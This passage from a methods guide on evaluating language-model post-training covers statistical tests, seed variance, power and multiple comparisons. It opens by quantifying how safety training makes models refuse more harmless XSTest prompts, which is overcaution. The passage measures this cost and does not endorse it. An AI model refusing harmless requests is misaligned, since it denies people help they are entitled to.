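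On all three models, PolicyAlign had lower average harmful compliance than SFT, higher harmless compliance and higher average ability, so it is the better choice however one weighs those three measures. Compared with the starting model, PolicyAlign involves a trade-off, because it also refuses more harmless prompts.

It helps to express that trade in terms of use. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, and $q$ the share of harmless requests that look as suspicious as XSTest's. If training lowers compliance with harmful requests by $\Delta h$ and with suspicious-looking harmless ones by $\Delta b$, the number of harmless requests affected for each harmful answer prevented is

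$$
\frac{(1-\pi)\,q\,\Delta b}{\pi\,\Delta h}
$$

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and 5% of harmless ones look suspicious. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PolicyAlign would then affect about 1.1 harmless requests per harmful answer prevented, and SFT about 2.7. If only 0.1% of requests are harmful, PolicyAlign's figure rises to about 11. These estimates assume that real harmful requests resemble the benchmarks, that other harmless requests are unaffected, and that all harmful answers are equally serious. A team building a public chatbot and a team building an internal tool for trained chemists could therefore make different decisions based on the same results.

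A team can also set limits on a method's side effects before it sees any results. If the limit were a 1-point drop on MMLU relative to standard DPO, the curriculum would pass on Qwen3-8B and fail on the other two models. If a method's strength is adjustable, the team can test several settings and compare it with the competing method at a setting where both refuse the same share of harmless requests.

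The abstract should report what got worse alongside what improved, for example: "On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, our method lowered average harmful compliance from 31.5% to 7.0%. It also lowered compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 94.4% to 88.8%. Average accuracy on three ability tests went from 43.8% to 44.6%."

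## Telling a real gain from noise

PolicyAlign raised the average ability score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 0.8 points. A change that small could easily be luck, even in a fair and careful comparison, for three reasons. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Training is also random. The *training seed*, the number that fixes a run's random choices, determines things like the order of the examples, so a different seed produces a different model.

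How much of this a researcher has to measure depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the researcher has to repeat |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint scores higher on these particular questions | The answers to each question |
| This checkpoint scores higher on questions of this kind | The answers, over many questions |
| The method improves this starting model | The answers, over many questions and several training runs |

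Papers often make a claim about a method after testing only one checkpoint. If a team trains one model and samples 64 answers to every question, it will know that model's accuracy very precisely. But all 64 answers come from the same weights, so they don't show what a second training run would have produced.

### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. If a model gets a share $\bar{s}$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

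$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}
$$

and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side will contain the true score about 95% of the time. For a model that scores 60% on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval is 4.3 points either way. The formula also works for a win rate without ties.

The simple standard error assumes that questions are independent, but some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages. In Miller's measurements on real models, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the simple one on MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems translated into several languages, and 3 times the simple one on DROP, a reading test. The same caution applies to safety tests that translate one set of requests into 60 languages.

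Sampling several answers to each question removes part of the error. With $K$ answers per question, the variance of the score is

$$
\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}
$$

where $x$ is the model's chance of solving a given question and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer to it. Extra answers shrink only the second term. Miller works through a case in which the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The researcher should average the $K$ scores for each question before calculating the standard error, because counting them as $K$ separate questions makes the result look too precise.

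Setting the temperature to 0 makes the answers repeatable, but it isn't a substitute for sampling several answers to each question. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, the total variance at temperature 0 is the same as with one sampled answer per question. All of that variance now comes from the choice of questions, so extra answers can't reduce it.

### One point on 200 questions

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compares a trained model that scored 90.5% on school arithmetic with its starting model, which scored 89.5%. Each answered 200 questions, so the trained model got 181 right and the starting model got 179.

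The standard errors of the two scores are √(0.905 × 0.095 / 200), or 2.07 points, and √(0.895 × 0.105 / 200), or 2.17 points. If the scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.07² + 2.17²), or 3.0 points. The 1-point gain is therefore a third of a standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.9 to +6.9 points.

That calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. When they answer the same ones, Miller recommends working with the difference on each question. Some questions are easy for both models and some are hard for both, and taking differences removes this shared variation. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the treated model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the starting model gets right. The gain and its standard error are approximately

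$$
\hat{G} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}
$$

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which is better, so the test ignores them. If the models are equally good, each remaining question is like a coin toss, and

$$
z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}
$$

should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. With only a few disagreements, it is better to work out the coin-toss probability exactly.

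In Verma's example, $b-c$ is 2, but the individual counts aren't given. At best, the trained model gained two questions and lost none. If the models were equally good, both questions would favour the same model half the time, so the p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided under that assumption) is 0.5. Any other pair of counts with the same difference gives a higher p-value, so even a paired test can't distinguish this gain from noise.

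The coin-toss view also gives the smallest gain that can be significant on a very small benchmark. Five disagreements in the same direction give a p-value of 0.063, and six give 0.031. With one answer to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the treated model would have to improve by at least 20 points, gaining six problems and losing none, for the p-value to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

### How many questions a 2-point gain takes

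*Power* is the probability that a test detects a gain of a given size when it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a gain $\delta$ and a 5% threshold, the number of questions needed is

$$
n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}
$$

where 1.96 comes from the threshold, 0.84 from the 80% power, and $V$ is the variance of the difference on one question.

Suppose the starting model scores about 60% and the researcher wants to detect a 2-point gain. If each model answers its own set of questions, $V$ is the sum of two variances, 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. Then $n$ is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.02², or about 9,400 questions per model.

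Suppose both models answer the same questions and disagree on 10% of them. A 2-point gain means the treated model wins 6% and loses 4%. The difference is +1 on 6% of questions, −1 on 4% and 0 on the rest, so $V$ is 0.10 − 0.02², or 0.0996. The number of questions needed falls to 7.84 × 0.0996 / 0.02², or about 1,950.

The number of questions needed depends on the disagreement rate, which a small pilot can estimate. At a rate of 20%, the number doubles to about 3,900. Sampling raises the rate, because two models that each solve a problem half the time will disagree on it half the time, even if they are identical. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest gain the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

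The formula also gives the smallest gain that a benchmark of fixed size can reliably detect. With 10% disagreement, that is about 4 points on MATH-500, which is more than many of the differences between rival methods.

### Training the model again

These calculations still concern a single checkpoint from each method. Suppose a researcher trains each of two methods $R$ times and takes $K$ answers per question from every run. The variance of the difference between their average scores is roughly

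$$
\frac{2s^2}{R} + \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{nKR}
$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between training runs, $\omega^2$ is how much the true difference between the methods varies from question to question, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the answer-sampling variances of the two methods. With one run each, the first term stays at $2s^2$ however many questions and answers there are. If $s$ is 1 point, two identical methods will differ by more than 2.8 points one time in twenty, even on an infinitely long benchmark. Against the untrained starting model, the first term is only $s^2/R$, because the starting model is a fixed checkpoint.

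The size of $s$ varies a great deal. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting and found standard deviations below 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. Verma reports about 5 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one recipe, changing only the seed, and the variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar people usually quote. Rerunning an unchanged recipe is the most direct way to find out how large a difference has to be to need explaining.

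The spread across seeds can also differ between the two sides of a comparison. *PRIOR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on two versions of SFT data before reinforcement learning, with three seeds each. One version averaged 69.58% with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the other averaged 67.47% with a standard deviation of 1.08 points. The first version led in every run, but a Welch t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.07 because three runs are too few to estimate the larger spread precisely.

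The number of runs needed per method follows from the same power formula, with $2s^2$ as the variance:

$$
R = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \cdot 2s^2}{\delta^2}
$$

With Verma's spread of $s$ = 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs per method, and a 2-point gain about 99. If $s$ is 1 point, the formula gives only four runs for a 2-point gain, but the number needed in practice is nearer six because the researcher has to estimate $s$ from the same few runs. Verma stresses that this estimate must come from independent runs, not from the variation between checkpoints of one run. Reducing the spread is sometimes easier than adding runs. In one of Verma's experiments, training with compressed 4-bit weights had about a third of the usual spread, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7.

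Repeating just the last stage of training measures only part of the variation between runs. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% from three runs of its final stage, all started from the same intermediate checkpoint. It states that this spread leaves out any variation from the earlier stages. That omission is fine for a method applied to a developer's release, because the release is a fixed starting point. If the method includes its own SFT stage, the researcher has to repeat that stage too.

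### Why one run each is not enough

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, tested the usual procedure by comparing a method with itself. For each of seven language tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in text, they trained 100,000 small neural networks that differed only in their seeds. They assigned half to "method A" and half to "method B", then tested for significant differences, which should have appeared about 5% of the time.

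| What they compared | Share of comparisons with a "significant" difference |
|---|---|
| One run of each | 11% to 34% |
| The best of 50 runs of each, chosen on development data | 9% to 29% |
| The scores of 25 runs of each | About 5% |

The significance test correctly showed that one model was better than another, but the better model had come from a luckier seed. Reimers and Gurevych therefore distinguish a model (one set of weights) from a learning approach (the procedure that produces it).

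Choosing the best run on development data doesn't reliably discard the unlucky ones, because a development score is itself noisy. Two runs can both score 78% on development data when one has a true accuracy of 80% and the other 76%. The researcher's choice between them can decide whether the method beats a rival at 79%.

These were small networks trained from random weights. Fine-tuned language models all start from the same checkpoint and may vary less, so the percentages don't apply to them directly, though the reasoning does. Reimers and Gurevych recommend at least six runs per method for a paired rank test at the 5% level, based on the same coin-toss arithmetic that requires at least six disagreements in McNemar's test.

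### Seeds that changed nothing

Repeating a run with different seeds is useful only if the seed changes the training. Li found after the main experiments that OXRL, the framework used to compare DPO's variants, had produced the same model with every seed. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training examples, uses seed 0 by default, and OXRL never passed it the run's seed. Nothing else in these runs was random, so DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

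After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but every DPO and SimPO run scored lower than the original scores, which had looked perfectly reproducible. DPO scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. SimPO scored between 36.85% and 41.09%, down from 43.44%.

The larger experiment with 20 variants may still have been affected. Twelve of the variants had identical final training loss across all five seeds, but their accuracies varied between seeds. Li doesn't explain this discrepancy.

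A standard deviation of zero should prompt a search for a bug, because it implies perfect precision and would make any difference significant in a t-test. Printing the first few training examples of two runs takes a minute and would have exposed this bug. Comparing their final losses is another easy check.

### No detectable gain, with a positive control

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex-RL*, show what a well-supported negative result looks like. Researchers have proposed many ways of choosing the data for RLVR, such as dropping problems that are too easy or giving some answers more weight. Liang and colleagues added eight methods of selecting or weighting answers, and three of adjusting the mix of subjects, to the same GRPO recipe. They trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, logic and science, ran every configuration with the same 12 seeds, and averaged the scores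 over 12 benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| What changed | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with ordinary sampling, against no training | +7.76 | 7.28 to 8.25 |
| Use only problems of middling difficulty | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| Keep the answers with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| Give more weight to answers with a strong training signal | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
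| Shift the subject mix during training, against a fixed mix | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |

The shared recipe clearly works, but none of the 11 additions produces a detectable gain. Running only three seeds would have been misleading. A method that keeps the half of the answers with the strongest signal led the selection methods in the first three seeds but fell below ordinary sampling over all 12 seeds.

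The 7.76 points are a *positive control*, an effect that a working experiment should detect, like the gain from correct rewards on OLMo. Without one, "no gain" could also mean that the training code was broken or that the evaluation couldn't detect an improvement. Liang and colleagues found that an earlier evaluation of their Llama models had silently scored some mathematics tasks as zero. After correcting it, they measured a gain of 10.25 points from GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B.

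A positive control of 7.76 points doesn't prove that the experiment could detect a half-point gain, so the intervals matter too. They cover only variation between training runs on these 12 benchmarks. The experiment also started from a pretrained model, and an instruction-tuned one would probably gain less from the recipe and from anything added to it.

### Many comparisons

Testing 11 methods gives luck 11 chances. If $m$ independent comparisons all have a true difference of zero, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is

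$$
1 - 0.95^m
$$

which is 43% for 11 comparisons and 64% for 20. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by $m$. For Li's 19 comparisons with DPO, it lowered the threshold to 0.0026. ORPO's p-value was 0.013 and that of another variant, DPOP, was 0.019, so without the correction a paper could have announced two improvements on DPO.

Holm's method gives the same protection and loses less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/$m$, the next with 0.05/($m$−1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. The conclusion here is the same, because SimPO's significantly worse result passes and ORPO's p-value then has to be 0.0028 or lower.

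Unreported comparisons also raise the chance of a false positive. A team that tests three model families on 12 benchmarks makes 36 comparisons, and at a 5% significance threshold it should expect about two false positives if the method does nothing. The choice of average can also change which method ranks first. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by their average on all 12 benchmarks and by their average on six, five of them in mathematics. The two averages put different methods first, and the rankings were negatively correlated. The team should choose one main comparison, including the benchmark or average and the comparison model, before it sees any results. It can report the rest as exploratory.

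Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers from four decades, lists this among the field's recurring concerns. Suppose a method's true gain is 1 point and the standard error is 2 points. Only an observed gain above 3.9 points is significant, so any significant gain will be at least about four times the true gain.

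### Choosing the best checkpoint

Training usually saves several checkpoints. Picking the one with the highest test score is another set of hidden comparisons, and its score benefits from luck just as the best of several tuning trials does. With ten equally good checkpoints whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, picking the highest adds about 2.3 points to the reported gain, because the starting model is a single checkpoint that was not selected this way.

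Verma describes a model trained to use a search engine. One checkpoint scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions each, but 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions from each source. With 36 questions, the 95% interval is about 16 points either way, far wider than most differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

As with other settings, the team can avoid this problem by choosing the checkpoint on separate development questions and treating every method alike. It can also fix the choice in advance, for example by always using the last checkpoint. Reimers and Gurevych suggest making the development set about as large as the test set, because choosing with a small one is almost random.

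### Undetected or negligible

"No significant difference" can mean that the method has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Verma's results on 200 questions are compatible with anything from a 4-point loss to a 6-point gain, so they are not evidence that the two models are equally good.

To show that a difference is negligible, a researcher first has to decide how large a difference would matter. The researcher must set this margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always find one that fits. An *equivalence test* with a margin of 1 point then checks whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss of more than 1 point. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie between −1 and +1.

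Liang and colleagues set no equivalence margin in advance and say that their results don't establish equivalence, but their intervals can illustrate the idea. With a margin of 1 point, training only on problems of middling difficulty would count as equivalent to ordinary sampling, since even its 95% interval is −0.67 to 0.82. Giving more weight to answers with a strong signal would not count as equivalent, because its interval is −3.28 to 1.57. Shifting the subject mix might still raise scores by more than a point.

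Someone deciding whether to adopt a method needs only the upper end of the interval. Keeping the answers with the most reward per token may or may not do harm, but the upper end of its interval is 0.08, so a worthwhile gain in accuracy looks very unlikely in this set-up.

Showing that a gain is negligible takes at least as much data as detecting one. If two models have the same true accuracy and disagree on 10% of questions, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 2,140 questions for a 2-point margin and about 8,570 for a 1-point margin. Both figures are for comparing two particular checkpoints. Showing that two methods are equivalent would also require repeated training runs.
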